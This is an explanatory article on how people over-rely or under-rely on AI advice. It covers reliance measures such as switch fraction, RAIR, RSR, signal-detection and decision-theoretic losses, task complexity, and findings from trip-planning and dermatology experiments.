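# Over-reliance and under-reliance on AI advice in simple and complex tasks

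## Reliance, trust and task complexity

When an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice, the person can over-rely on the advice by following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting it when it is right. In 2024 Sara Salimzadeh, Gaole He and Ujwal Gadiraju, computer scientists at Delft University of Technology, argued that people under-rely on AI in simple tasks and over-rely on it in complex ones, without noticing when the advice is wrong. Their evidence came from an experiment in which participants planned trips with an AI system's help.

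Decisions made with AI advice are common. *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2023), a survey of earlier experiments, notes that judges have used software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and that doctors and lenders have similar tools for diagnosis and credit risk. *Living in the Age of AI* (Salimzadeh, 2024), the doctoral dissertation that contains the trip-planning experiment, gives accountability, ethics and law as the reasons for keeping a person in the decision. Keeping a person involved helps only if they can improve on the system's answers, or at least avoid making them worse.

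Suppose a driver always has two roads to choose from, and a route planner recommends the faster one two times in three. A driver who follows every recommendation takes the slower road on a third of all trips. Ignoring the planner avoids those mistakes but also loses the benefit of its good recommendations. The driver does best by working out on each trip whether the recommendation is wrong.

### The two-stage decision

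The driver's final choice does not show whether either error occurred, because someone who takes the recommended road may have deferred to the planner or may have meant to go that way anyway. To distinguish these cases, experimenters often use a two-stage decision. The participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. The first answer shows roughly what the person would have done without help.

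If a person's first answer already matches the AI's advice, their final answer shows little about reliance, because they had no reason to change it. The final answer is more informative when the first answer and the advice differ. If the question has only two possible answers, there are then four possible outcomes, since either the first answer or the advice is correct, and the person either switches or keeps their answer.

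| | Person switches to the AI's answer | Person keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong at first | Appropriate reliance: follows right advice | Under-reliance |
| AI wrong, person right at first | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance: overrides wrong advice |

Some arithmetic shows what is at stake in these four cells. Let the driver, unaided, pick the faster road half the time, regardless of whether the planner happens to be right. Over 30 trips the planner is right on 20 and wrong on 10. Driver and planner disagree on 15 trips, and the planner is right on 10 of those and the driver on 5. A driver who never switches makes 15 good choices. One who always switches makes 20, and one who switches only when the planner is right makes 25. (On the other 5 trips both pick the slower road from the start, and no skill in handling disagreement can rescue those.)

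So a driver can gain simply by following the planner more often, even without discernment, the ability to tell good advice from bad. Going from 20 good choices to 25 does require discernment. Measures of reliance differ in whether they capture how often people follow advice or how well they discern.

The scheme is harder to apply when there are more than two possible answers, because driver and planner can disagree and both be wrong. A driver who switches from one slow road to another on the planner's advice has over-relied but is no worse off. The two-stage procedure is also somewhat artificial, since most drivers look at the recommended route before forming a view of their own. Committing to an answer first may make participants think harder or make them reluctant to change their answer, and either effect could lead them to rely on the advice less than they would in ordinary use.

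Engineers and psychologists knew about both errors long before the current generation of AI. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley used "misuse" to mean over-reliance on automated equipment, such as that in aircraft cockpits, and "disuse" to mean neglect of it. They wrote that misuse can show up as a failure to monitor the equipment, and that disuse often begins when operators stop heeding a warning after too many false alarms. John Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), connected the two errors to the operator's trust, which they called calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Operators who trust a system too much are liable to misuse it, and those who trust it too little are liable to disuse it.

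### Reliance and trust

Lee and See treat trust as a cause of reliance, which is a reason to distinguish the two. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the AI will help a person reach their goal in an uncertain situation, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the advice, and researchers infer it from the person's decisions. Trust is only one influence on reliance. A tired clerk with forty files left may accept recommendations from a system they think little of, while a specialist who thinks highly of the same system may still overrule it on a case they know well.

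How people feel about an adviser can differ from how much they use its advice. In November 2026, City St George's, University of London, reported on three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people in total. Most participants preferred human advice, but AI advice influenced their decisions about as much.

Many people have reported preferring a human adviser to an automated one, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. Musso pointed out in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* that it remained unclear whether this preference affected how people use advice once they have it. Musso and Kappes (2023) asked 138 people in one study and 578 in another which kind of adviser they preferred. The participants then played an investment game, with incentives for good results, over 32 rounds in the first study and 26 in the second. Some received advice from an AI and others from a human,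 and the researchers analysed how far each participant took the advice into account.

The 2026 result suggests that a preference for human advisers makes little difference to how much AI advice influences people, at least in this setting. It does not quite show people relying on something they distrust, because someone can prefer a human adviser and still trust an AI enough to act on its recommendations. Participants in these games also received advice without having to ask for it, and aversion might matter more where people decide whether to consult an AI in the first place. Finally, the finding concerns only the amount of influence, and two advisers can have equal influence without people following them when they should.

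Questionnaire answers therefore cannot replace measures of behaviour in testing the claim about simple and complex tasks. People may report more trust in an AI on complex tasks without over-relying on it there, and their behaviour could change a lot even if their trust scores stayed the same.

### What makes a task complex

Everyday usage doesn't clearly separate simple tasks from complex ones. Salimzadeh and colleagues took their definition from management researcher Robert Wood's 1986 theory of task complexity. Wood broke a task down into a product, the acts a person must perform to make it, and the information cues the person uses along the way. In his theory, complexity depends on the acts and the cues, and it has three dimensions.

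Component complexity is the number of distinct cues a person has to process. A driver who compares two roads by distance alone has very few cues to process. Tolls, roadworks, weather and fuel prices would each add more.

Coordinative complexity concerns the steps a task requires and their sequence. A courier with six parcels, each due within a particular hour, has to put the stops in a workable order, which is harder to organise than a single delivery even if every address is equally easy to find.

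Dynamic complexity is change in a task's cues or steps while someone is doing it. For example, a courier's plan no longer works when an accident closes a bridge along the way.

Salimzadeh and colleagues illustrate the counting with a two-stage decision about reoffending. The participant sees a defendant's race, gender, age, number of prior offences, charge, degree of charge and days in custody. Those seven cues and the AI's prediction give a component complexity of 8. There are three acts (a first decision, a look at the prediction and a final decision), so coordinative complexity is 3. Nothing changes during the task, so dynamic complexity is 0. Because the AI's advice counts as a cue, adding an AI system makes a task slightly more complex by this measure. A confidence score adds another cue, and an explanation adds one or more.

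Wood expressed overall complexity as a weighted sum:

TC(overall) = α · TC(component) + β · TC(coordinative) + γ · TC(dynamic)

The formula has limited practical use because nobody knows how the three dimensions trade off against one another. Salimzadeh and colleagues therefore scored each dimension separately, which means that some pairs of tasks cannot be ranked. If one task has more cues and another has more steps, neither is more complex overall. The labels "simple" and "complex" clearly apply only when one task scores at least as high as the other on every dimension.

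The counts can also grow in ways that have little to do with what a person experiences. Under the survey's rules, *n* features and all their combinations count as 2ⁿ − 1 cues, so two features make three cues (each feature and the relation between them). Some explanations let participants change features and see how the AI's prediction changes. Salimzadeh and colleagues score such an explanation by the number of extra combinations it lets participants examine, 2ⁿ − 1 − *n*, or 120 for seven features. In one reoffending study with seven versions of the same task, this raised the dynamic complexity of one version to 120 while the other six stayed at 0. Few participants can have explored 120 combinations, so the score is better read as an upper limit on what they could have examined.

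### Complexity, difficulty and uncertainty

Complexity in Wood's sense depends only on the task, while difficulty also depends on the person doing it. A route across London has the same junctions and roadworks for an experienced taxi driver as for a visitor, but only the visitor finds it hard. More complex tasks tend to be more difficult, but practice can make a task less difficult without making it less complex. This may be why an experiment by Suzanne Tolmeijer and colleagues, cited by Salimzadeh and colleagues, used two levels of complexity and found no effect on participants' performance. The participants apparently learned as they went.

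The distinction between complexity and difficulty affects how an experimenter can test the 2024 claim. An experimenter can set complexity in advance by adding cues or steps, but has to measure difficulty through participants' unaided accuracy or their own reports of effort. If complexity rises and unaided accuracy does not fall, the task has become longer or busier but not harder for those participants, and a change in their reliance would need an explanation other than difficulty.

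Uncertainty is a separate property, the degree to which the available information leaves the outcome open. Predicting a coin toss involves almost no cues and a single step, yet it is as uncertain as a two-way prediction can be. The right total for a long column of figures is never in doubt, even though checking it involves many cues. In the dissertation, Salimzadeh similarly contrasts deterministic settings, where an AI system can exploit its computing power, with volatile ones, where it may fail to keep up with changing conditions.

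The two properties can move in opposite directions. Removing the traffic report from the driver's task leaves one fewer cue, which lowers the task's component complexity but makes the fastest road harder to predict. Salimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that missing information can make a task more prone to error and that their scoring framework cannot account for this.

Uncertainty also complicates the definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance, because both assume that advice is either right or wrong. A route planner may recommend the road with the better odds on a day when a lorry overturns on it. Judged by the outcome, a driver who followed the advice over-relied, even though the choice was good given what anyone could have known at the time. Experiments avoid this problem by scoring every answer against a key, but which decisions count as mistakes then depends on the key chosen.

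### How earlier experiments handled complexity

For their 2023 survey, Salimzadeh and colleagues searched the main publications in human-computer interaction from January 2019 to August 2022. They screened 5,037 search results and kept 127 articles. Each article had at least one experiment in which people made decisions with an AI system's help and the researchers measured the results quantitatively.

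Very few of these studies varied or controlled complexity. Salimzadeh and colleagues name three, with differing results. In one, the joint performance of people and AI fell as the number of visible features rose. In another, participants had more trouble spotting the AI's errors when they saw more features. The third, the Tolmeijer experiment, found no effect. When authors explained their choice of task at all, they sometimes said only that plenty of data existed or that an earlier study had used the same task.

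Salimzadeh and colleagues then scored the tasks themselves and sorted them into bands.

| Dimension | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component (cues) | below 5: 33.7% | 5 to 9: 40% | above 9: 26.2% |
| Coordinative (steps) | below 5: 25.9% | 5 to 50: 56.8% | above 50: 17.2% |

Dynamic complexity was rare, with 95% of the tasks scoring between 0 and 2. It usually arose because participants could choose whether and when to see the AI's recommendation, so the number of steps varied from person to person.

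The figures for component complexity are more informative than those for coordinative complexity. The boundaries for cues are based on the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold between five and nine items in short-term memory. By that standard, nearly three quarters of the tasks were of low or medium complexity. The boundaries for steps come from the sample itself, with the bottom quarter of scores labelled "low" and the top quarter "high", so roughly half of the tasks had to fall in the middle however complex they were. The step count also includes every question in an experiment. One study of quality control in a drinking-glass factory scored 420 because it asked each participant 210 questions. Fatigue may well affect how people use advice by the end of such a long session, but each decision about a glass may have been simple.

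The subject of a task was a poor guide to its complexity. Component scores for reoffending tasks ranged from 8 in one study to 132 in another, which also asked about loan repayment and showed the relations among 18 variables in scatter plots. Two experiments on reoffending may therefore be less alike as tests of reliance than an experiment on reoffending and one on house prices.

In the survey, task complexity also tended to rise with stakes and required expertise, which makes it risky to test the 2024 claim by comparing old studies. More than 93% of the low-complexity tasks carried low stakes and required no special knowledge, while complex tasks more often resembled real professional work, with greater risks and a need for expertise. If people in the complex studies followed AI advice more, it might have been because they had more cues to process, faced serious consequences for a mistake,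 or lacked the training to judge the case themselves. Only an experiment that raises complexity within one task, and keeps the stakes and required knowledge the same, can separate these explanations.

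## How reliance can rise while appropriate reliance falls

An experiment that varies only complexity can still mislead if it measures reliance badly, because one measure can rise while another falls on the same decisions. The 2024 claim rests on such a difference in the trip-planning experiment, where a common measure of reliance rose with complexity while appropriate reliance and accuracy fell.

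### Five measures

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gives formulas for the main measures. In its two-stage experiment, 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions.

Agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's advice ÷ all decisions

Switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases of initial disagreement

RAIR = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

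RSR = right first answers kept ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

Accuracy with initial disagreement = correct final answers in cases of initial disagreement ÷ cases of initial disagreement

The agreement fraction doesn't account for the answer a person gave before seeing the AI's advice. Someone whose first answers match the AI's on 80% of questions scores 80% even if they never change an answer. If a task gets easier for both the person and the AI, they will agree more often, and the fraction will rise without anyone relying on the advice.

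The switch fraction solves that problem by excluding cases where the person and the AI initially agreed. But it doesn't account for whether the advice was right. A person who switches in 30 of 100 disagreements scores 0.30 whether all 30 switches were improvements or all 30 were mistakes.

RAIR (relative AI reliance) and RSR (relative self-reliance), which Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, do take correctness into account, but each covers only some of the disagreements. RAIR counts only cases in which following the advice is correct, so it cannot detect over-reliance. A person can also get a perfect score on either measure without judging the advice. Someone who always follows it gets a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never changes an answer gets a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1.

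The two measures also require different behaviour. People have to change their answers to score well on RAIR but only have to keep them to score well on RSR, so stubbornness lowers RAIR and raises RSR. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) expected a biased AI system to affect RAIR more than RSR, partly because changing an answer takes more effort than keeping one.

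Accuracy with initial disagreement combines both kinds of case into one number, which depends heavily on how often people's first answers were right. It also includes cases where the first answer and the advice were both wrong, which RAIR and RSR exclude.

Another problem is that each participant's score rests on few questions. He et al. gave participants questions in batches of six, with wrong advice on two. A participant's RSR for one batch is therefore based on at most two cases, and it is undefined if the participant initially got both wrong. Averages over many participants are more informative than one person's score.

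### A worked example

This invented example shows how reliance and appropriate reliance can move in opposite directions. Suppose a group of people disagree with an AI system 60 times on a simple task and 60 times on a complex one, and each question has two possible answers.

| | Simple task | Complex task |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong at first | 20 | 30 |
| Person switches to the right advice | 5 | 15 |
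| Person right at first, AI wrong | 40 | 30 |
| Person keeps the right answer | 36 | 18 |
| Switch fraction | 9/60 = 15% | 27/60 = 45% |
| RAIR | 5/20 = 0.25 | 15/30 = 0.50 |
| RSR | 36/40 = 0.90 | 18/30 = 0.60 |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | 41/60 = 68% | 33/60 = 55% |

On the complex task, switching tripled and RAIR doubled, but RSR and accuracy both fell. People followed ten more pieces of right advice than on the simple task, but also eight more pieces of wrong advice. A researcher who reported only switching and RAIR might wrongly conclude that people made better use of the AI on the complex task.

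When there are only two possible answers, simple arithmetic connects the measures. Let *p* be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right. Then:

Switch fraction = *p* × RAIR + (1 − *p*) × (1 − RSR)

Accuracy with initial disagreement = *p* × RAIR + (1 − *p*) × RSR

A rise in relative AI reliance (RAIR) increases both switching to the AI's advice and accuracy. A fall in relative self-reliance (RSR) increases switching and reduces accuracy by the same amount, so reliance can rise while accuracy falls.

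The 13-point drop in accuracy was at least partly due to people's first answers, which were worse on the complex task. These were right in 40 of the 60 disagreements on the simple task and 30 of the 60 on the complex one, so people would have scored 67% and 50% if they had ignored the AI. The advice gained them one correct answer on the simple task and three on the complex one, so in that sense it helped more on the complex task, where their accuracy was lower.

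If they had treated advice on the complex task as they did on the simple one, with a RAIR of 0.25 and an RSR of 0.90, their accuracy would have been 57.5%. About 11 points of the drop therefore come from worse first answers, and only 2.5 from the change in behaviour. Accuracy with initial disagreement is a poor way to compare reliance across tasks of different difficulty unless the researcher also reports how often people's first answers were right.

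The change in behaviour does harm only when the AI is right in fewer than about 55% of disagreements. Above that, people gain from the extra switching even though they also follow more wrong advice. If the AI had been right in 40 of the 60 disagreements, for example, people would have given 28 correct answers with their simple-task habits and 32 with their complex-task habits.

RAIR and RSR have also moved in opposite directions in real experiments. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations that included examples had a higher RAIR than those who saw explanations based on features of the case, but a lower RSR than those who saw no explanation. The intervals were wide, from 0.3% to 32.9% for the increase in RAIR and from 1.0% to 24.6% for the decrease in RSR. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that Schemmer and colleagues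 found explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR.

Harder cases don't always produce this trade-off. In the explanation-style experiment, high-ability participants had higher RAIR and higher RSR on high-complexity cases than on low-complexity ones.

### Higher accuracy without better judgement

The converse mistake is to see accuracy go up and conclude that people have become better at judging advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out how far reliance and accuracy constrain each other when a decision has two possible answers. Their framework does not need a first answer. A person sees the task and the advice together and either follows the advice or overrides it. Three identities then hold, with every quantity a share of all decisions:

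Adherence = right advice followed + wrong advice followed

AI accuracy = right advice followed + right advice overridden

Final accuracy = right advice followed + wrong advice overridden

Adherence is the same as the agreement fraction. Suppose an AI system is right in seven cases out of ten, and a person follows seven of its ten recommendations. If those are the seven right ones, the person gets everything correct. If the person follows six right recommendations and one wrong one, they also override a right one, so they get two cases wrong and their accuracy is 80%. At worst, they follow all three wrong recommendations and only four right ones, and their accuracy is 40%. A person who follows a 70%-accurate AI 70% of the time can therefore have a final accuracy anywhere from 40% to 100%.

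A person with no discernment follows right and wrong advice at the same rate. In this case they would follow 70% of the right advice, which is 49% of all decisions, and override 30% of the wrong advice, which is another 9%. Their expected accuracy is 58%. In general, for adherence *A* and AI accuracy *P*:

Expected accuracy without discernment = *A* × *P* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *P*)

If the AI is right more than half the time, this expected accuracy rises steadily with adherence and reaches the AI's own accuracy only when the person follows all of its advice. With the 70%-accurate system, increasing adherence from 50% to 90% raises expected accuracy from 50% to 66%, even though the person is no better at telling good advice from bad.

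Schoeffer and colleagues give a more extreme example with two hypothetical interventions. Before either intervention, people follow half of the advice and get half of their decisions right. Both interventions raise accuracy to 60%. The first cuts adherence to 30%, and all the advice people still follow is correct. The second raises adherence to 90%, and accuracy improves even though every remaining override rejects correct advice.

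In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to the AI's advice raised measured appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations made people follow advice more often, and this increase did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. An "appropriate reliance" score that pools all decisions can rise because people follow advice more often, if most of the advice is right.

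The same identities give the condition for complementarity, at least as far as beating the AI is concerned. Someone who follows everything matches the AI's accuracy. From there, each override of wrong advice gains one correct answer and each override of right advice loses one, so the person has to override more wrong recommendations than right ones. That is possible only if adherence is above 2*P* − 100%. For an AI that is right 70% of the time the threshold is 40%, and for one that is right 90% of the time it is 80%. A person who overrides more than a fifth of the second system's advice cannot beat it, however well they choose. (To count as complementarity in the full sense, the result must also beat what the person would have achieved alone.)

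Luck can produce the same result in small samples. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that a person who cannot tell good advice from bad, and who follows 70% of the advice from a 70%-accurate AI, has about an 18% chance of beating the AI over ten decisions.

They also applied the framework to earlier experiments. In one, by Liu and colleagues, participants followed 85.9% of the recommendations of an AI that was about 67% accurate, and got 61.5% of decisions correct. In a later study of explanations and fairness, participants who saw no explanations followed 59.6% of the recommendations of an AI that was 57.1% accurate, and got 59.5% correct. Final accuracy differed by only two points, but the first group overrode correct advice more than twice as often as wrong advice and was about six points less accurate than the AI. In the second group, slightly more than half of the overrides were justified,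 which made participants slightly more accurate than the AI.

### Separating the amount of reliance from discernment

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, offers a way to measure the two things separately. It distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person tells signal from noise, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person requires before reporting a signal. For example, a nervous sentry may have the same eyesight as a relaxed one but raise the alarm much more often because he requires less evidence.

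To apply the theory to advice, treat right advice as the signal and following it as the report. The hit rate is then RAIR, and the false-alarm rate is 1 − RSR. Sensitivity (*d*′) and criterion (*c*) are:

*d*′ = *z*(RAIR) − *z*(1 − RSR)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(RAIR) + *z*(1 − RSR)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and smaller proportions become negative. A *d*′ of 0 means the person follows right and wrong advice equally often. A higher *c* means the person is more reluctant to switch.

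In the 60-disagreement example, *c* falls from 0.98 on the simple task to 0.13 on the complex one, and *d*′ falls from 0.61 to 0.25. People became much readier to switch and worse at telling when they should. If *d*′ had stayed at 0.61 while RAIR rose to 0.50, RSR would still have dropped from 0.90 to about 0.73. Greater readiness to switch can therefore explain more than half of the fall in RSR, so a falling RSR is weak evidence that people have become worse judges of advice.

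*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the same theory to tests in which people check AI-assisted work for errors. The best criterion depends on how common errors are, how much harm comes from missing one and how much comes from "correcting" something true. The paper describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes. A person can therefore follow some wrong advice without over-relying, if a stricter criterion would have done more harm by making them reject right advice than it would have prevented. The paper also addresses the problem that *z* is infinite for observed rates of 0% or 100%, which are common when a test has few errors. The usual correction adds half a case to the numerator and one case to the denominator.

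In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used signal detection to explain results from ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on topics including skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted right advice only 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. Those pooled rates give a *d*′ of roughly 0.43, which indicates a weak ability to tell right advice from wrong, and a *c* of roughly 0.63, which indicates considerable reluctance to switch.

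Berger and colleagues compared this with having a second person, who had not seen the advice, break the tie whenever the first person and the AI disagreed. The tiebreakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but went against it only 47% of the time when it was wrong. Overall accuracy was 4.45 percentage points higher than with ordinary advice. Calculated from the pooled rates, the tiebreakers' *d*′ was about 0.48, hardly better than before. Most of the gain in accuracy seems to have come from siding more often with AI systems that were right 77% of the time. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, applied the same theory to an experiment on disclaimers.

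A second approach measures how much payoff is lost to each kind of error. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own, in effect the switch fraction. It then compares the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's advice, and picks whichever answer has the higher expected payoff.

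The comparison uses four scores. The baseline is what the better of the two, person or AI, would achieve alone. The benchmark is what the rational decision-maker achieves by choosing between them case by case. The third score is the best the rational decision-maker could do if it had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, and the fourth is the real person's score. The gap between the benchmark and the third score is the reliance loss, caused by following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the third and fourth scores is the discrimination loss, caused by following the AI on the wrong occasions. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, which is the most that combining person and AI could add.

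Here is the calculation for the 60-disagreement example, assuming that the rational decision-maker can always tell who is right.

| Correct answers out of 60 | Simple task | Complex task |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: always keep or always switch | 40 | 30 |
| Benchmark: ideal choices | 60 | 60 |
| Ideal choices with the same number of switches | 49 | 57 |
| Actual choices | 41 | 33 |
| Reliance loss | 11/20 = 0.55 | 3/30 = 0.10 |
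| Discrimination loss | 8/20 = 0.40 | 24/30 = 0.80 |

On the simple task, the larger loss comes from switching too rarely. On the complex task, people switch 27 times when the ideal number is 30, so nearly all of the loss comes from switching on the wrong occasions. Judged by their overall rate of switching, they slightly under-rely on the advice, even though they follow wrong advice 12 times. So whether someone "over-relies" can depend on whether the researcher looks at single decisions or at the overall rate.

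No one can always tell who is right, so the table overstates what a real person could gain. Guo and colleagues treat this kind of calculation as an upper bound and lower that bound by grouping similar cases.

They applied this distinction when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with an AI's help. Explanations had not improved performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their scores very little. Most of the loss came from poor discrimination between good and bad advice. Helping participants recognise the AI's likely errors could therefore have raised their scores much more than getting them to trust it less.

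In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the rational decision-maker gained almost nothing by using their judgement, so no change in reliance could have produced much complementarity.

### Trust and reliance among dermatologists

A study of doctors found the same pattern in real data. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 images of skin lesions. For each image, the dermatologists placed a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malignant", saw the AI's rating, and could then move the slider. The researchers made the AI wrong on five images and told them it was about 80% accurate.

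Dermatologists who reported more trust in the system had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. They followed more of its advice, both right and wrong, so trust was associated with how much they relied on the system, not with better judgement. More experienced dermatologists trusted the system less, and through this lower trust, experience was associated with a lower RAIR and a higher RSR.

These links were weak. The test statistics imply that trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in RAIR and 4% in RSR. The article reports 24.1% and 21%, but these look like correlations mislabelled as shares of variance. The dermatologists were also asked about their trust in the system just after using it, so trust may have led them to follow its advice, but following the advice may also have increased their trust.

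Overall, the dermatologists rarely changed their minds. They switched from a wrong answer to right advice in 139 of 1,384 cases (a RAIR of 10.0%) and kept a right answer against wrong advice in 487 of 569 (an RSR of 85.6%), giving it up in the other 14.4%. Taken at face value, these rates show worse than no discernment, because the dermatologists were more likely to switch when the advice was wrong than when it was right.

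The scoring probably exaggerates this. Küper and colleagues counted any final rating near the middle of the scale as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from 70 to 55 after wrong advice on a malignant lesion therefore counted as misled, and one who moved from 30 to 55 after right advice counted as unmoved. Measuring how far people shifted towards the advice gave the opposite result, with slightly larger shifts after right advice than after wrong advice.

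Even these poorly chosen switches raised accuracy slightly, from 63.9% to 64.9% on the study's counts, because people had far more chances to correct a mistake by following correct advice than to make one by following incorrect advice.

### How studies measure appropriate reliance

Researchers have not settled on a common measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Sixteen reported accuracy, ten reported relative AI reliance (RAIR) and nine reported relative self-reliance (RSR), so at least one reported RAIR without RSR. Thirteen measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. Eight used the agreement fraction and eight used the switch fraction. The review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the wider literature probably separates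 the amount of reliance from discernment less often than these figures suggest.

Even measures with the same name can lead to different conclusions. The formulas in the review's appendix divide over-reliance and under-reliance by all cases of initial disagreement. In the 60-disagreement example, under-reliance is then 25% on both tasks, because people rejected right advice 15 times on each. Measured as 1 − RAIR, it falls from 75% to 50%.

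Raees and Papangelis sort the definitions into three groups. Ten studies took the "traditional" view, which compares the advice with the final answer and ignores the first answer. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two used a "dominance" view, which classifies each combination of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed.

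The choice of measure can reverse a study's conclusion. By the traditional count, the dermatologists over-relied on 625 of 1,115 pieces of wrong advice (56%) and under-relied on 1,251 of 4,237 pieces of right advice (30%), which makes over-reliance look like the bigger problem. Calculated from RSR and RAIR, over-reliance for the same decisions is 14% and under-reliance is 90%. Most of the difference in over-reliance comes from 543 cases that the traditional count includes as over-reliance even though the dermatologist's rating was already wrong before the wrong advice appeared.

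## The trip-planning experiment and what its figures show

The experiment behind the 2024 claim varied complexity within a single kind of task. In *Dealing with Uncertainty*, Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024) asked 258 people to plan invented trips with help from an AI system that gave wrong advice on one trip in three. Some participants had four facts to weigh for each trip, and others had eight or twelve.

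### How the experiment worked

Each participant had to find the route that kept both travel time and cost as low as possible. They read a short scenario, studied a map and information about the routes, and made a two-stage decision. The AI system's recommendation came with a visual and written explanation.

The researchers varied only component complexity, the number of features participants had to consider. Four features counted as low complexity, eight as medium and twelve as high, under the bands used in the 2023 survey. Each feature affected the trip's length, cost or both. The researchers presented the features separately and asked participants to treat the traffic features as unrelated and equally important, so a longer list gave participants more to process but no new interactions to work out.

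The experiment also varied uncertainty. In what the study calls the diagnostic task, half of the participants planned a trip for the present moment and saw an exact value for every feature. In the prognostic task, the rest planned a trip two weeks ahead and saw ranges or estimates, and sometimes a probability, such as a high chance of congestion at rush hour or a low chance of rain.

The experiment combined three levels of complexity with two of uncertainty, and the researchers randomly assigned about 43 participants to each of the six conditions. Each participant planned three trips, and the AI gave wrong advice on one of them, chosen at random. The AI was therefore 66.7% accurate in every condition, so its accuracy cannot explain differences in reliance between conditions.

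The participants were native English speakers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They completed a tutorial, a practice trip and a quiz on the features before they started. The researchers excluded 27 of the 285 people they recruited because they failed the quiz or an attention check. Participants earned £8 an hour, plus 20 pence for each correct answer.

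Salimzadeh and colleagues predicted that people would trust the AI more in complex tasks but that their reliance on it would be less appropriate, and they predicted the same for uncertain tasks. They also predicted that appropriate reliance would be low in tasks that were both complex and uncertain.

### Results for complexity

The table gives the average for each level of complexity, with about 86 people per column. The *p*-values come from a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares groups by ranking their scores, and are corrected for multiple tests.

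| | Low (4 features) | Medium (8) | High (12) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| Switch fraction | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.003 |
| RAIR | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.001 |
| RSR | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.38 | <0.001 |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.61 | <0.001 |

Participants who were given more features to consider switched to the AI's answer more often but made worse final choices. From low to high complexity, the rate of switching to right advice after a wrong first answer (RAIR) nearly doubled, while the rate of keeping a right first answer against wrong advice (RSR) fell by 26 points.

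Nearly all of the harm occurred as the number of features rose from four to eight. Follow-up comparisons found reliable differences between low complexity and the other two levels on RAIR, RSR and both kinds of accuracy, but none between medium and high on these measures. Only switching rose reliably at each step. From eight to twelve features, average RAIR, RSR and accuracy all rose slightly. The claim that reliance rises with complexity while accuracy falls therefore holds in this experiment only for the increase from four to eight features.

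With four features, participants were also 12 points more accurate than the AI. With eight or twelve features, they were less accurate than the AI and would have done better on average by accepting its every recommendation.

### Uncertainty, trust and the hardest trips

Uncertainty had similar effects.

| | Trip now | Trip in two weeks | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
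| Switch fraction | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| RAIR | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| RSR | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.1 |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Accuracy | 0.72 | 0.60 | <0.001 |

Here the two common measures of reliance moved in opposite directions. People planning a trip two weeks ahead switched to the AI's answer more often but agreed with it less often overall. Both can happen if people initially disagreed with the AI more often, and Salimzadeh and colleagues say that initial disagreement was frequent in the complex and uncertain tasks. The fall in RSR was not statistically significant, so the evidence that uncertainty made people abandon correct answers is weak.

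Neither complexity nor uncertainty had a significant effect on trust. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after their three trips, and the analysis adjusted for their confidence with numbers, affinity for technology, familiarity with AI and general readiness to trust it. Salimzadeh and colleagues planned their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. Still, participants' behaviour changed between conditions without a matching change in the trust they reported.

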